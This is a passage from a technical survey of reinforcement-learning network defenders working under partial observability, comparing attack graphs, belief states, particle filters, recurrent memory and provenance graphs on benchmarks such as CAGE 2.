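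*A Cyber Range Evaluation*, from the same group, tested policies on an emulated network of 37 machines with simulated staff at work. Average scores closer to zero are better. Against an attacker who explored widely, the best learned policy scored −8,597, doing nothing scored −10,875, and the hand-written rule scored −12,157. Against an attacker who headed straight for the payroll server, doing nothing scored −2,883, better than the learned policy's −5,812. Five people with experience in log analysis, split between the two attackers, averaged about −2,900 against each.

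Much of the gap between the learned policy and the people comes from false alerts, which the people were much better at ignoring. While staff were working, each monitored attack step had a 3.3% chance of a false alert in each 30-second interval. The graph language had 49 types of attack step, and the researchers could link alerts to only 11 of them.

### What a static graph leaves out

Phan and colleagues object that tools like MulVAL produce their graphs in advance, so the graphs can't reflect how events depend on each other over time. They were proposing a rival method, but the office example supports their objection. The facts include "the administrator logs in to Workstation 4" as if this were always true. In the story, the attacker had no credential to steal until the administrator's only login, a week after the first infection. The graph correctly shows that the theft must come before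 the login to the file server, but not that the theft became possible on a particular day, or how long ago that was.

An attack graph's rules can include stolen credentials, as the office graph's do, but a model's designers may leave most of them out. The model behind the 37-machine test had one user account per machine, and its attacker could obtain credentials only by guessing passwords. The researchers at first gave the defender an action that removed accounts, but they dropped it because the attacker mostly took over the root account, and removing that account broke the machine. The finished agent could only shut machines down or cut them off from other subnets.

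An attack graph has no node for a flaw that nobody has reported, and an agent whose reward depends on known risk gains nothing by guarding against it. Nadeem, Verwer and colleagues (2022) note in *Alert-driven Attack Graph Generation using S-PDFA* that even published flaws reach the scanners late, which leaves blind spots. Nyberg and colleagues had no data on vulnerabilities in their test network, so they assumed that every machine had a vulnerability. This keeps machines from looking safe just because their flaws are unknown, but the graph can no longer show which machines are easier to break into.

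The graph also leaves out individual programs. Its node for control of the file server is the same whether the login came from the administrator doing normal work or from a script started by the bookkeeper's attachment. That difference can determine whether the defender should act.

### Graphs that change with the evidence

A Bayesian attack graph deals with the uncertainty about what the attacker already holds. Each node carries a probability, and alerts raise or lower it. Suppose that, as in the earlier example, the attacker has copied the administrator's credential in one case out of ten. Suppose also that the theft triggers an alert half the time, and that the same alert appears in 5% of cases without a theft. After an alert, Bayes' rule gives the probability of theft as

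(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 0.53.

If no alert appears, the probability of theft falls to about 6%. With the rewards in the table above, locking the account is better than patching once that probability exceeds about 16%, so the agent should lock the account after an alert and patch otherwise. The graph's nodes and edges have not changed, but the agent can now tell many of the cases apart.

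*Dynamic Security Risk Management Considering Systems Structural and Probabilistic Attributes* uses an attack graph and a Bayesian network to choose countermeasures on a limited budget while an attack is under way. Attack graphs often contain loops, since an attacker can move from one machine to another and back. An ordinary Bayesian network can't contain loops, so they have to be removed first.

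The same idea fits the POMDP framework, in which the defender acts on a belief about the hidden state. Hu, Zhu and Liu (2020) had already modelled defence against staged attacks as a POMDP and used Q-learning to find a policy, as Nyberg and Johnson mention. In Nyberg and colleagues' simulator, the hidden state is the set of attack steps taken, and each observable step has its own chance of a false or missed alert. The agents in the 37-machine test had no memory of their own, but their input was a database of every step reported so far. An alert about a stolen credential would still be in the database a week later, but it would be stored as a fact, without a probability or date.

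An attack graph can also include time. Nyberg and Johnson gave each attack step a random duration, although their agent couldn't see how much of it had passed. In *From attack trees to timed stochastic games*, Caiazzi, Iannucci and colleagues criticise most model-based response systems for leaving out time, because real attacks and defences are not instantaneous. Their method turns attack trees, which are attack graphs with a single goal, into games that include time. In *Optimizing Cyber Defense in Dynamic Active Directories through Reinforcement Learning*, Goel, Moore and colleagues (2024) worked with attack graphs of Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions, in networks that change over time. Such a graph could gain an edge when the administrator logs in to Workstation 4.

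Nadeem and colleagues built graphs from alerts alone, with no list of vulnerabilities or map of the network. Their program, SAGE, removes repeated alerts, assigns the rest to attack stages and arranges them in a sequence for each pair of attacker and victim. It uses these sequences to learn an automaton, a model made of states and the transitions between them. The same alert can lead to different states depending on its context. For example, a scan counts as reconnaissance at the start of an intrusion but as a sign that the attack is progressing when it occurs halfway through.

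On data from a security-testing competition, SAGE reduced more than 330,000 alerts to 93 graphs in under a minute. The graphs also showed that in 84.5% of cases, attackers who had reached a goal by a long path took a shorter one when they attacked it again, which no list of vulnerabilities could show. The attackers remembered what they had learned, so a defender who has just expelled one should expect a repeat attack to be faster.

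SAGE is a tool for analysts who study past attacks, and Nadeem and colleagues didn't connect it to a defending agent. Its graphs can include an attack through an unknown flaw if the attack set off alerts, but they contain only paths that somebody has already taken. MulVAL can show a path that no attacker has tried yet. An agent that needs warning of both unknown flaws and untried paths would need both kinds of graph.

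Missing dates, outdated permissions and uncertainty about past thefts are therefore faults of static graphs, and researchers have found ways to fix each of them. Monotonicity can also be dropped, but large graphs then become much harder to analyse. The lack of detail about individual programs is harder to fix. An attack graph stays small because one node covers every way of reaching the same position. To distinguish the administrator's login from the attacker's, the graph would have to record which process opened each connection and what started that process. It would then need a node for every event, which would make it a log of what happened on the network instead of a map of possible steps.

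## Does missing information cost more after the first foothold?

Phan and colleagues argue that agents relying on coarse maps of a network can't distinguish attack stages that are under way at the same time. If so, such agents should do worse as an intrusion advances. Phan and colleagues give this argument as one reason for building DeepStage, but don't test it separately. Whether it is true depends on how much a missing fact harms the defence at each point in an intrusion. CAGE 2 is simple enough to work this out for one fact.

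### One alarm, two right answers

Le and Stadler's formal model of CAGE 2 contains a case of state aliasing. The service that the attacker exploits determines whether the attacker gets user access, which Remove can end, or superuser access, which only Restore can end. On one workstation, for example, exploiting FTP gives user access and exploiting SSH gives superuser access, but both produce the same alarm, which doesn't name the service. Root access is a separate level, which the attacker reaches by escalating from either of the other two.

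Analyse doesn't help the defender choose. The defender moves before the attacker in each step, so the attacker can escalate in the same step that the defender uses Analyse. The result then shows root access, but by then Remove no longer works. If the attacker doesn't escalate, Analyse only returns the same alarm.

In this illustrative example, 30% of alarms on an enterprise server mean that the attacker has superuser access. Restore carries a penalty of 1 point, as in CAGE 2. A failed Remove carries a penalty of 5 because the attacker stays on the server for five steps before the defender notices.

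| Defender's rule | Cost if user access (70%) | Cost if superuser access (30%) | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always Remove | 0 | 5 | 1.5 |
| Always Restore | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Choose by access level | 0 | 1 | 0.3 |

An agent that sees only the alarm can do no better than 1.0, so the missing fact costs it 0.7 points per alarm.

If p is the chance of superuser access, c the cost of Restore and F the larger cost of a failed Remove, the loss from not knowing the access level is

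min(pF, c) − pc.

The loss is small when the agent is already nearly sure of the access level. With p at 1%, always using Remove loses only 0.04 points compared with knowing the access level. The loss is also limited. If the penalty for a failed Remove were 500 points instead of 5, the agent would still restore every time and still lose 0.7 points. Larger penalties for mistakes therefore don't increase the loss as long as a safe action with a fixed penalty is available. The loss grows if the safe action's penalty rises too.

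This ambiguity affects five of the model's 11 machines: three workstations and two enterprise servers. On the other six, every service that the attacker can exploit gives superuser access, so the agent needs to know only which machine raised the alarm. Those six include all four machines in the operational subnet, so in CAGE 2 this form of aliasing does not occur in the last subnet the attacker reaches.

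The stakes change in the opposite direction. The agent loses only 0.5 points for five steps of attacker access to a workstation, less than it loses for one Restore. If only these penalties counted, the agent should never restore a workstation and would gain nothing from knowing the attacker's access level there. That access level matters only because an attacker who stays on a workstation can move on to a server.

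### When a summary loses nothing

Sinha and Mahajan (2024), in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, give two conditions under which the agent's state z is as good as the full history h of observations and actions:

- **Reward:** the expected reward of each action is the same given z as it is given h.
- **Prediction:** the probabilities for the next agent's state, after each action, are the same given z as they are given h.

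If both conditions hold, the best policy based on z achieves as much reward as the best policy based on the whole history. In the office, a state made up of current alerts does not meet the reward condition, because it leaves out last week's memory read. The expected loss from doing nothing today is higher when that read is taken into account.

A belief state always meets both conditions, but calculating it requires a model of the network and the attacker. Much smaller states sometimes meet them too. *Approximate information state for approximate planning and reinforcement learning* (2020) gives the example of a factory machine that wears out as it runs. The operator can keep it running or pay to stop and inspect it, and needs to know only its condition after the last inspection or repair and the time since then. The Analyse action in CAGE 2 is a similar inspection, but those two facts would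 not be enough there, because the risk to one machine depends on the attacker's access to others.

In another example from the same work, observations arrive late. The agent then needs its belief about the situation at the time of the newest data and every action it has taken since. This applies to real alerts. *CyberWorld* (2026), a design for a defender that learns a model of its network, treats them as incomplete and delayed.

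The agent's state can also leave out anything that affects neither the reward nor the facts that future rewards depend on, so it doesn't have to predict every observation. For instance, a defender could ignore the office printer's error messages if they had no connection with intrusions.

Both conditions compare the agent's state with the history, but the history may itself lack the important fact. CAGE 2 alarms never identify the exploited service, so even a perfect memory of past alarms can only change the agent's estimate of the odds of superuser access. Removing the rest of the loss would require a sensor that identifies the service.

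### How much can a nearly correct summary lose?

Merging situations that are almost alike may cost little. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, proved a limit on the loss for MDPs, in which the agent could have seen the full state. Let Q*(s, a) be the expected total reward for taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. If merged states have equal Q* values for every action, the best policy for the merged problem is also best for the original. If the values differ by at most ε for every action, and each reward lies between 0 and 1, the loss from any starting state is at most

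2ε / (1 − γ)².

The agent's horizon is roughly 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 steps for γ = 0.9 and 100 steps for γ = 0.99. The bound grows with the square of the horizon. For ε = 0.001, it is 0.2 out of a possible total reward of 10 with the shorter horizon, but 20 out of a possible 100 with the longer one. With γ = 0.99, the bound guarantees nothing once ε reaches 0.005, because it then equals the largest total reward the agent could earn. A defence against patient attackers needs a long horizon, and the guarantee weakens as the horizon grows.

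Actual losses can be much smaller than this worst-case bound. In the example with Remove and Restore, treated as a single decision (γ = 0), the value of Remove differs by 5 points between the two merged situations. The bound is therefore 10 points, but an agent that always chooses Restore never loses more than 1.

A designer usually doesn't know the Q* values in advance and may instead merge states with similar rewards and transitions. Abel and colleagues' bound for this method grows with the cube of the horizon and with the number of states, so it has no practical use for a problem the size of CAGE 2, which has about 10³⁹ states by Le and Stadler's estimate.

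Abel and colleagues also measured the loss in five small test problems. In one, a taxi has to deliver passengers, and the policy kept its full value until ε reached about 0.02. Its value then fell sharply because merging states had removed a fact the taxi needed to finish the job. In a randomly generated problem with many near-optimal policies, the value declined smoothly. The theft in the office resembles the taxi problem because an agent that has lost track of the stolen credential may never take the one action that would end the intrusion.

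### Why a policy without memory can fail badly

The bound of Abel and colleagues applies only if the merged states are similar. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994) showed in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* that merging just two dissimilar states can cause an arbitrarily large loss. In their example, two states look identical to the agent, but action A is right in one and action B in the other. The right action gives a reward of R and moves the agent to the other state, while the wrong one gives −R and leaves the agent where it is.

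An agent that sees the true state earns R at every step, for a discounted total of R/(1 − γ). An agent with no memory that always picks the same action earns R once at best, then loses R at every later step. The difference is

2γR / (1 − γ).

With R = 1 and γ = 0.99, the first agent earns 100 points and the second loses 98. Choosing at random brings the average to zero because the agent no longer gets stuck. Alternating between A and B earns at least 98 and only requires the agent to remember its last action.

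A CAGE 2 agent could get stuck in a similar way if it kept using Remove on a machine where the attacker had root. An agent trained with PPO might try Restore by chance and escape. But randomness doesn't help with a single alarm, because a random mixture of Remove and Restore has an expected penalty between 1.0 and 1.5.

Singh and colleagues designed their example to show the worst case. *Learning Policies with External Memory* points out that policies without memory perform fairly well in many partially observable problems, although finding the best one is computationally hard. The theory therefore allows anything from no loss to a very large one. It doesn't establish whether the loss is greater in early or late stages, so any such rule has to come from how intrusions unfold.

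### Reasons to expect a larger loss later

McFadden and colleagues call stolen credentials and established persistence typical hidden facts, and both usually arise after the first foothold. Before then, the defender may not know who is scanning the network, but the attacker holds nothing inside it. Afterwards, each of the office's 13 machines could be clean, accessed by the attacker at user level or fully under the attacker's control, which gives about 1.6 million combinations. Each credential the attacker may have stolen doubles that number. Many of these combinations can't occur in practice, but a short summary still has to merge far more situations than before the break-in.

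Some situations that look the same to the agent need different responses. A quiet network may be safe, or it may contain a back door that the attacker will use next month. An attacker who reuses an administrator's credential looks like the administrator. Martinez and colleagues note that the defender sees only the consequences of a compromise and can't directly see where the attacker is. *CyberWorld* adds that attacks appear both as changes on single machines and as movement across the network, so the agent's state has to cover both.

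Several machines can also be at different stages at once. The attacker may be copying records from the file server while breaking into another workstation. DeepStage describes the whole network with one set of stage probabilities that add up to 1. Probabilities of 0.5 for lateral movement and 0.5 for exfiltration could mean that both are happening, or that only one is and the probabilities don't show which. DeepStage's agent also receives an encoded graph of system events, which may resolve the ambiguity, but the stage probabilities alone have the same weakness that Phan and colleagues criticise in coarser methods.

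Mistakes also become more harmful, whether the defender isolates a machine or leaves it connected. Isolating Workstation 4 by mistake stops one person from working, whereas isolating the file server stops everyone who needs a file. Leaving the server connected may expose the customer records, so the defender no longer has a safe action that limits the loss and causes little disruption.

Part of this increase can come from the scoring. DeepStage's reward multiplies the security result by a weight that rises from 0.5 in reconnaissance to 2.0 in exfiltration. Phan and colleagues write that the weight on the cost of a response typically falls in later stages, to permit stronger action, but the values they list also rise from 0.5 to 2.0. Both weights therefore quadruple. If the costs in the Remove and Restore example rose in the same way, the loss would go from 0.7 to 2.8 points, even though the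 agent's uncertainty would not have increased.

### Reasons to expect a smaller loss later

An attacker who takes more steps leaves more traces. If each step had an independent 50% chance of triggering an alert, the chance that five steps would trigger none would be about 3%. In CAGE 2, the Analyse action reveals root access once the attacker has escalated, so the escalation is easier to interpret than the earlier step on the same machine.

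However, the defender may not get more evidence. *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees* (2026) gives the simulated attacker new actions for misdirecting the defender and evading detection, and existing defender policies are not robust to the strategies these actions allow. Alerts may also reveal an intruder's presence but not which credentials the intruder holds.

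Late in an intrusion, the same response may be right whatever the missing fact is. Once customer records are leaving the file server, the defender should probably disconnect the server whether or not the attacker also has a back door on Workstation 7. The back door still matters for the clean-up. In the formula above, p is close to 1 in such cases, so the loss is close to zero.

A coarse state can also be easier to learn from. Adding ten yes-or-no fields to the agent's state multiplies the number of possible inputs by 1,024, and late-stage situations may be rare in training because a competent agent stops most intrusions early. McFadden and colleagues trained agents to disguise malware from a detector and gave some of them full access to the detector's internal state. Over 20 training runs for each setting, full access did not guarantee better performance. The difficulty of learning from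 a larger input also applies to network defence, although their task was different.

### What an experiment would have to vary

CAGE 2 can't show whether missing information does more harm after the first foothold, because every episode starts with a foothold and the attacker never steals a credential. The comparison between DeepStage and an attack-graph agent can't show this either. The two agents differ in their actions and rewards as well as their states, and the gap between their scores is nearly the same at every stage.

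A suitable experiment would train two agents that differ only in one field of their state, such as whether the attacker holds the administrator's credential. The attacker, network, alerts, actions and reward would be the same for both. For each stage k, the researchers would compare average results when the field is available throughout with those when it is missing only during that stage:

Lₖ = J(field available) − J(field missing in stage k),

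where J is the average total reward. A late-stage penalty would mean that Lₖ is larger for lateral movement and exfiltration than for reconnaissance and initial compromise. One field might favour a particular stage, so the researchers would need to repeat the test with others, such as the exploited service or the presence of a back door.

The experiment would also have to vary the alert rate and the penalties for mistakes separately from the stage. Otherwise, a larger loss could be due only to weaker sensors or heavier penalties in later stages. Counting stolen records and hours of downtime alongside the reward would show how much of the difference comes from the reward weights.

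An agent with a richer state may score lower than one with a simpler state after one million training steps but higher after ten million. The researchers would therefore have to train both agents until their scores stopped improving, and repeat the training with many random starts. Training a third agent that sees the true state would show how much any defender could gain from better information.

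The researchers would also have to decide which stage to assign the loss to when the defender misses a fact. In the office example, the defender misses the credential theft during privilege escalation, but the loss comes a stage or more later, when the attacker takes the records. Counting the loss at that later stage would make missing information look more harmful there, even though the useful evidence was available earlier. Restarting the simulation from saved points before and after the theft, with the field hidden for different periods, would separate the effect of missing information early from the effect of missing it late.

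## Does remembering past events improve the defence?

An alert from last week can influence today's action only if the agent's state still contains information about it. A designer can store the last few observations, set flags for important events, let a neural network learn what to remember, or calculate the probability of each possible situation. McFadden and colleagues recommend most of these remedies, but eight of the 66 papers they reviewed acknowledged the problem of hidden information and did nothing to address it.

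### Stacking recent observations

The simplest way to give the agent memory is to make its state a window of the last k observations. In CAGE 2, a four-step window takes 4 × 52 = 208 bits. A window needs no model of the attacker, but anything older than k steps is lost. An agent that acts every five seconds, like the one Du and Kiekintveld trained, would need a window of about 121,000 observations to reach back a week.

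Foley and colleagues gave a four-step window to the controller that chose between their two specialists, and this controller never misidentified the attacker. An earlier controller, trained with PPO, correctly identified B-line in 76.8% of episodes after four steps but never correctly identified Meander. With the same specialists, the new controller raised the average score from −21.21 to −17.56 against Meander, but only from −13.14 to −13.00 against B-line. The two controllers also learned by different methods, so the window may not explain the whole gain.

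### Flags for earlier events

A flag is a field reserved for one kind of event. CAGE 2 reports a scan only in the step after it happens, so a designer could add a one-bit flag for each machine that switches on at the first scan and stays on. These flags add only 13 bits and record whether each machine has been scanned since the start of the episode.

The designer has to know in advance which events matter, and simple flags don't record the order of those events. In the reconstruction of CAGE 2 by Le and Stadler, the attacker chooses an exploit from the services it found in its last scan. A decoy that was already running during that scan can fool the attacker, but one started later can't until the attacker scans again. The flags "scanned" and "decoy running" have the same values whether the decoy started before or after the scan.

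Foley and colleagues gave one agent an extra bit that showed whether its last action had succeeded. Against B-line, this agent averaged −14.43, compared with −16.80 for the earlier design it built on. When they withheld the bit from the trained agent, its average fell to about −30. The agent had learned to rely on the bit, so this drop overstates how much worse an agent trained without it would perform.

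### Letting a network learn what to remember

A recurrent network carries a list of numbers, m, from one step to the next and updates it with each new observation:

mₜ = g(mₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ).

Training adjusts the function g. DeepStage estimates the attack stage with a long short-term memory network (LSTM), in which learned gates control how much old information to keep. A transformer instead takes a series of earlier steps as input and learns which of them matter for the present decision.

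Neither type needs a list of important events or a description of the attacker, but both need a lot of training data. The network learns to remember an event only if doing so improves its results often enough during training, so it is hard for it to learn to remember a rare credential theft that causes harm hundreds of steps later. The numbers in m also have no labels, so an analyst can't easily check whether they record the theft.

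Du and Kiekintveld's agent uses one recurrent neural network to model the computer network and another to summarise the attacker's behaviour from a window of recent observations and actions. During training, the second neural network must predict the attacker's next action and target, and the testbed supplies the correct answers, which the agent no longer needs once it is trained.

To test the attacker summary, Du and Kiekintveld removed it from a simplified version of their agent. The average score fell from −62 to −78 against the cautious attacker and from −48 to −58 against a bolder one. With five training runs per version, both gaps are smaller than two standard errors. The agent without the summary still had a recurrent model, so the experiment measures the benefit of modelling the attacker rather than of memory in general. In some episodes, the full agent alternated between isolating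 and rebooting a machine while the summary was unsettled, which disrupted users for no benefit.

A simpler memory can work better than a more complex one. *Learning Robust Penetration Testing Policies under Partial Observability* (Simon, Libin and Mees, 2025) compared several kinds of memory for agents that play the attacker. Adding past information to the observation outperformed both an LSTM and a transformer.

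### Calculating a belief

A belief state keeps no list of past events. It holds the probability of each possible true state, given everything the agent has observed and done. At each step, the agent updates it with

bₜ(s′) = η · O(oₜ | s′, aₜ₋₁) · Σₛ T(s′ | s, aₜ₋₁) bₜ₋₁(s).

The sum predicts the new state from the old belief. O then weights each possible state s′ by how likely the new observation is in that state, and η scales the results so that they add up to 1.

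In this invented example, a single server starts clean. In each step, the attacker has a 20% chance of gaining user access to a clean server and a 50% chance of turning user access into root. An alert appears in 5% of steps when the server is clean, in 50% when the attacker has user access, and in only 10% when the attacker has root, because root access makes it easier to hide. The defender only watches, and sees an alert in step 1 but not in step 2.

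| | Clean | User access | Root |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting belief | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Prediction for step 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Chance of an alert | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| **Belief after the alert** | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Prediction for step 2 | 0.23 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| Chance of no alert | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| **Belief after no alert** | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.43 |

Each belief is the product of the two rows above it, divided by the sum of these products across all states. For user access in step 1, this is 0.20 × 0.50 / (0.80 × 0.05 + 0.20 × 0.50) ≈ 0.71.

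The alert in step 1, followed by no alert in step 2, suggests that the attacker has moved on to root. If neither step had produced an alert, the chance that the attacker had root would be only 6%. An agent that sees only the latest observation can't distinguish these cases, since neither shows an alert in step 2.

The difference affects what the agent should do. In the earlier example, Restore had a penalty of 1 and a failed Remove had a penalty of 5. After the alert and the silence, Remove has an expected penalty of 0.43 × 5 ≈ 2.2, so Restore is better. After two quiet steps, the expected penalty for Remove is 0.3, so Remove is better.

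The belief about this server consists of three numbers, however long the intrusion lasts. But the agent needs to know the probabilities in T and O, and T includes the attacker's behaviour.

### Approximating the belief with samples

The agent's belief has to cover states of the whole network, rather than each server separately, because an attacker who controls one machine can use it to reach others. Le and Stadler estimate that CAGE 2 has about 10³⁹ such states, and no computer could store a probability for each. The number of calculations per update grows with the square of the number of states, to roughly 10⁷⁸.

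A particle filter replaces the full list with a sample of possible states, called particles. States that are more probable appear more often in the sample. Le and Stadler's filter works as follows:

1. Pick a particle at random from the previous sample.
2. Set a copy of the simulator to that state and carry out the defender's last action, followed by the attacker's move.
3. Keep the resulting state if the simulator produces exactly the observation that the defender received. Otherwise discard it.
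4. Repeat until the new sample is full.

For the server above, a filter with 1,000 particles starts with 1,000 copies of the clean state. About 14% of the simulated first steps produce an alert, so the filter must simulate about 7,100 steps to get 1,000 that match the observed alert. Around 710 of those 1,000 have user access, in line with the exact belief.

A particle filter needs more computation when observations are unusual. If only one simulated step in 10,000 matches what the defender saw, the filter needs about ten million tries to collect 1,000 particles. A sample that small can also miss a rare but important possibility. If the chance of a stolen credential is one in 10,000, the sample will contain no such case about 90% of the time.

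### PPO with a filtered belief

BF-PPO, Le and Stadler's method, combines this filter with PPO. The policy network can't take 10³⁹ probabilities as input, so at each step BF-PPO draws one particle at random and gives it to the network as if it were the true state. The particle includes details that alerts don't, such as which services the attacker has discovered. However, one particle can't show whether the chance of root access is 50% or 95%, so the agent will sometimes act on an unlikely guess.

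Le and Stadler compared BF-PPO with the published scores of Cardiff, which combines PPO with a hierarchical design and is the top agent on the CAGE 2 leaderboard. The scores are averages over 100 episodes.

| Attacker | Steps | Cardiff | BF-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-line | 30 | −3.41 | −3.42 |
| B-line | 50 | −6.41 | −6.24 |
| B-line | 100 | −13.76 | −12.82 |
| Meander | 30 | −5.64 | −4.22 |
| Meander | 50 | −8.69 | −6.92 |
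| Meander | 100 | −16.60 | −11.56 |

BF-PPO reduced the total penalty by 30% against Meander, far too large a difference to be chance, but its lead against B-line after 100 steps is smaller than two standard errors. B-line follows a direct route, so the agent can probably infer more from the latest observation about where the attacker is and what it will do next. Meander explores, so the agent has more to gain from a record of where the attacker has been.

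Le and Stadler also retrained Cardiff to compare learning speed. In four training runs of 40,000 episodes each, BF-PPO's scores levelled off while Cardiff's were still rising. But BF-PPO has to run the simulator many times per step to refill its sample, so learning in fewer episodes doesn't necessarily take less computing time.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of memory, because the two agents also differ in design. In addition, BF-PPO's filter ran the CAGE 2 simulator, which contains the attacker's script, so some of the gain against Meander may come from having an exact model of Meander's behaviour.

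### The same agents with and without a belief

Hammar, Li and colleagues (2025) report a more direct test in *Adaptive Network Security Policies via Belief Aggregation and Rollout*. They ran four learning agents on CAGE 2, first with only the latest observation and then with a particle filter. Besides PPO and Cardiff, they used PPG and DQN, two other standard training algorithms. The table gives the average cost of a 100-step episode against B-line. Cost is the score without its minus sign, so lower is better.

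| Agent | Latest observation | Particle filter |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 280 | 119 |
| PPG | 338 | 299 |
| DQN | 479 | 462 |
| Cardiff | 13.69 | 13.31 |

The filter more than halved the cost for PPO but made little difference to the other agents. Hammar and colleagues treat Cardiff's results with and without the filter as statistically equivalent. Even with the filter, PPO's cost was almost nine times that of Cardiff without it.

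PPO's results also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 114 without the filter and 58 with it. Hammar and colleagues attribute this to training runs that settled on different policies, some of them poor. Le and Stadler's BF-PPO also combines PPO with a particle filter, but its cost against the same attacker was 12.82. The two filtered versions differ by about 106 points, so details of training and input matter a great deal.

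The Cardiff result is the closest to a null result for memory in CAGE 2, but it has two limitations. Cardiff is hierarchical, and it may already use some information from earlier steps to choose between its specialists. Hammar and colleagues also ran this test only against B-line, where BF-PPO gained little too. Testing Cardiff with and without a filter against Meander would be more informative.

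### Searching ahead from the belief

An agent with a belief and a simulator can also plan while it runs. It simulates many possible futures from the particles and picks the action with the best average result. POMCP is a standard method of this kind. *Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using Causal Modeling and Tree Search* (Hammar, Dhir and Stadler, 2024) introduced a faster version, C-POMCP.

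C-POMCP uses a structural causal model, a set of equations that gives each variable as a function of its direct causes and random noise. For example, the attacker's access to a machine depends on its previous access, its last action, the decoys running there and chance. The equations define a causal graph, which shows which actions can still affect the total reward. C-POMCP leaves the other actions out of its search. Analyse, for example, can't affect the reward in the last step of an episode, because the defender has no time left to use the result. Finding exactly which actions to leave out is as hard as solving the original problem, so C-POMCP uses an approximation.

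In the 2025 tests on CAGE 2, both methods used a particle filter and had the same search time per step. These are their average costs against B-line.

| Search time per step | POMCP | C-POMCP |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 seconds | 38.71 | 25.05 |
| 1 second | 34.50 | 17.42 |
| 5 seconds | 33.06 | 13.23 |
| 30 seconds | 29.51 | 13.32 |

Because C-POMCP and POMCP both kept a belief, C-POMCP's lead must come from a better search. Even with 30 seconds to search, POMCP did worse than Cardiff did when given only the latest observation, so an agent that remembers past events well can still choose poor actions.

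The 2024 work describes C-POMCP as two orders of magnitude more efficient than Cardiff, because it needs less than 15 seconds of search instead of hours of training. But C-POMCP has to search at every step, while Cardiff, once trained, chooses an action in about 0.01 seconds. At 15 seconds per step, C-POMCP takes 25 minutes to run a 100-step episode, so 12 episodes take as long as Cardiff's 300 minutes of training.

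### Merging beliefs and adapting to change

The main method in the 2025 work does part of the planning in advance. Hammar and colleagues reduced each state of CAGE 2 to the attacker's location, its target and the decoys in place, which left 427,500 combinations. The original model has more than 10⁴⁷ states. This is more than in Le and Stadler's model because the two models describe the network differently.

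Hammar and colleagues then rounded each belief over these combinations to the nearest belief on a fixed grid. A finer grid can represent more degrees of uncertainty but takes longer to solve. For CAGE 2 they used the coarsest possible grid, in which every belief puts all its probability on one combination, so the policy treats the most likely combination as certain. The policy took 8.5 minutes to compute and had a cost of 15.19 against B-line.

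During an episode, the method looks one or two steps ahead from the unrounded belief and can then simulate the precomputed policy for another 10 or 20 steps (rollout). This lowered the cost to between 13.2 and 13.3, about the same as Cardiff and C-POMCP. Planning with knowledge of how uncertain the situation was therefore reduced the cost by about two points against B-line.

Hammar and colleagues proved that if the best achievable costs for any two merged beliefs differ by at most ε, the estimated cost is wrong by at most ε / (1 − γ). This guarantee weakens as the horizon grows, as does Abel and colleagues' bound for merged states.

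The method had a larger advantage when the network changed. In a second test, all decoys stopped working after step 20, as if the attacker had learned to recognise them. Cardiff's cost rose to 57.45, or 56.45 with a particle filter. The method kept the cost to 37.89 with rollout and the longest lookahead, but the cost was 58.23 with the shortest lookahead and no rollout. All versions had a belief, so the lower cost came from planning with a model that took the change into account.

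Hammar and colleagues also tested the method on real software, with eight servers under attack and a defender that could restore any of them. To estimate how often each attack causes alerts, they collected data for 24,386 steps of 30 seconds, or more than eight days. PPO and the rollout method performed about equally, with costs of 19.71 and 20.12. After new background programs changed the pattern of alerts, PPO's cost rose to 49.71, but the rollout method's rose only to 20.92. The rollout method adapted in 19 seconds once it had an updated model, whereas PPO needed more than 30 minutes of retraining.

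### When the attacker behaves differently

A particle filter needs a correct model of the attacker, and a recurrent network needs enough training against relevant attackers, so an unexpected attacker causes different problems for each.

Suppose the filter's designer in the server example assumed a 5% chance per step of escalation to root, when the real chance is 50%. After the same alert and silence, the filter estimates a 5% chance that the attacker has root access, instead of 43%. The agent then chooses Remove, expecting a penalty of 0.26 when the true expected penalty is about 2.2. Every step of the calculation is correct, and the agent cannot tell from the result that the model is wrong.

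The error is worse if the model treats a possible move as impossible, because states that depend on that move then have a probability of zero, which no evidence can raise. Le and Stadler's filter also never finishes if the defender receives an observation that the model can't produce, because the filter keeps drawing states until its sample is full.

One remedy is to treat the attacker's strategy as another hidden variable. C-POMCP includes it in its particles, so the filter can give more weight to B-line or Meander as evidence comes in. This works only for strategies in the model. If an attacker follows none of them, the filter will still favour whichever fits best.

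A learned memory has no explicit attacker model that could be wrong, but what it keeps depends on the attackers it trained against. For example, if an attacker scanned only one machine in the first four steps and explored widely afterwards, Foley and colleagues' controller could classify it as B-line and choose the B-line specialist, which did very badly against Meander. A longer memory would help only if the controller had also learned to revise its choice.

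Designers can repair a filter more quickly because they can correct one probability without retraining everything, but they first have to notice the error and find the right value. Hammar, Dhir and Stadler proved that in CAGE 2, observations alone do not determine the effects of the defender's actions. The defender must either already know the underlying model or test the actions in controlled experiments.

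## Does a causal record of system events beat an attack graph in the later stages?

An attack graph has one node for control of the file server, regardless of who logs in. A provenance graph is more detailed, with a node for each process, file, user and connection, and a timestamped edge for each recorded effect of one on another. Phan and colleagues built DeepStage on provenance graphs because they expected this detail to help an agent follow an intrusion as it spreads. Their experiments come closest to testing whether it helps in the later stages.

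### What the graph records

Phan and Bauschert give an example in their work on StageFinder, a March 2026 program that estimates the attacker's stage. On a workstation, the Windows command tool PowerShell starts the download program wget, which writes a file called payload.exe, and the file then runs. The workstation logs these three events separately. Meanwhile, the network sensor Zeek raises an alert about a possible malicious download from an outside address.

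StageFinder joins these entries into one graph. Edges run from PowerShell to wget, from wget to the file, and from the file to the process it becomes. The alert and the outside address are also nodes, with edges to the process responsible for the download. Administrators use PowerShell and wget every day, so each log entry could be harmless on its own. The chain from a download to a running program with an alert attached is much more suspicious.

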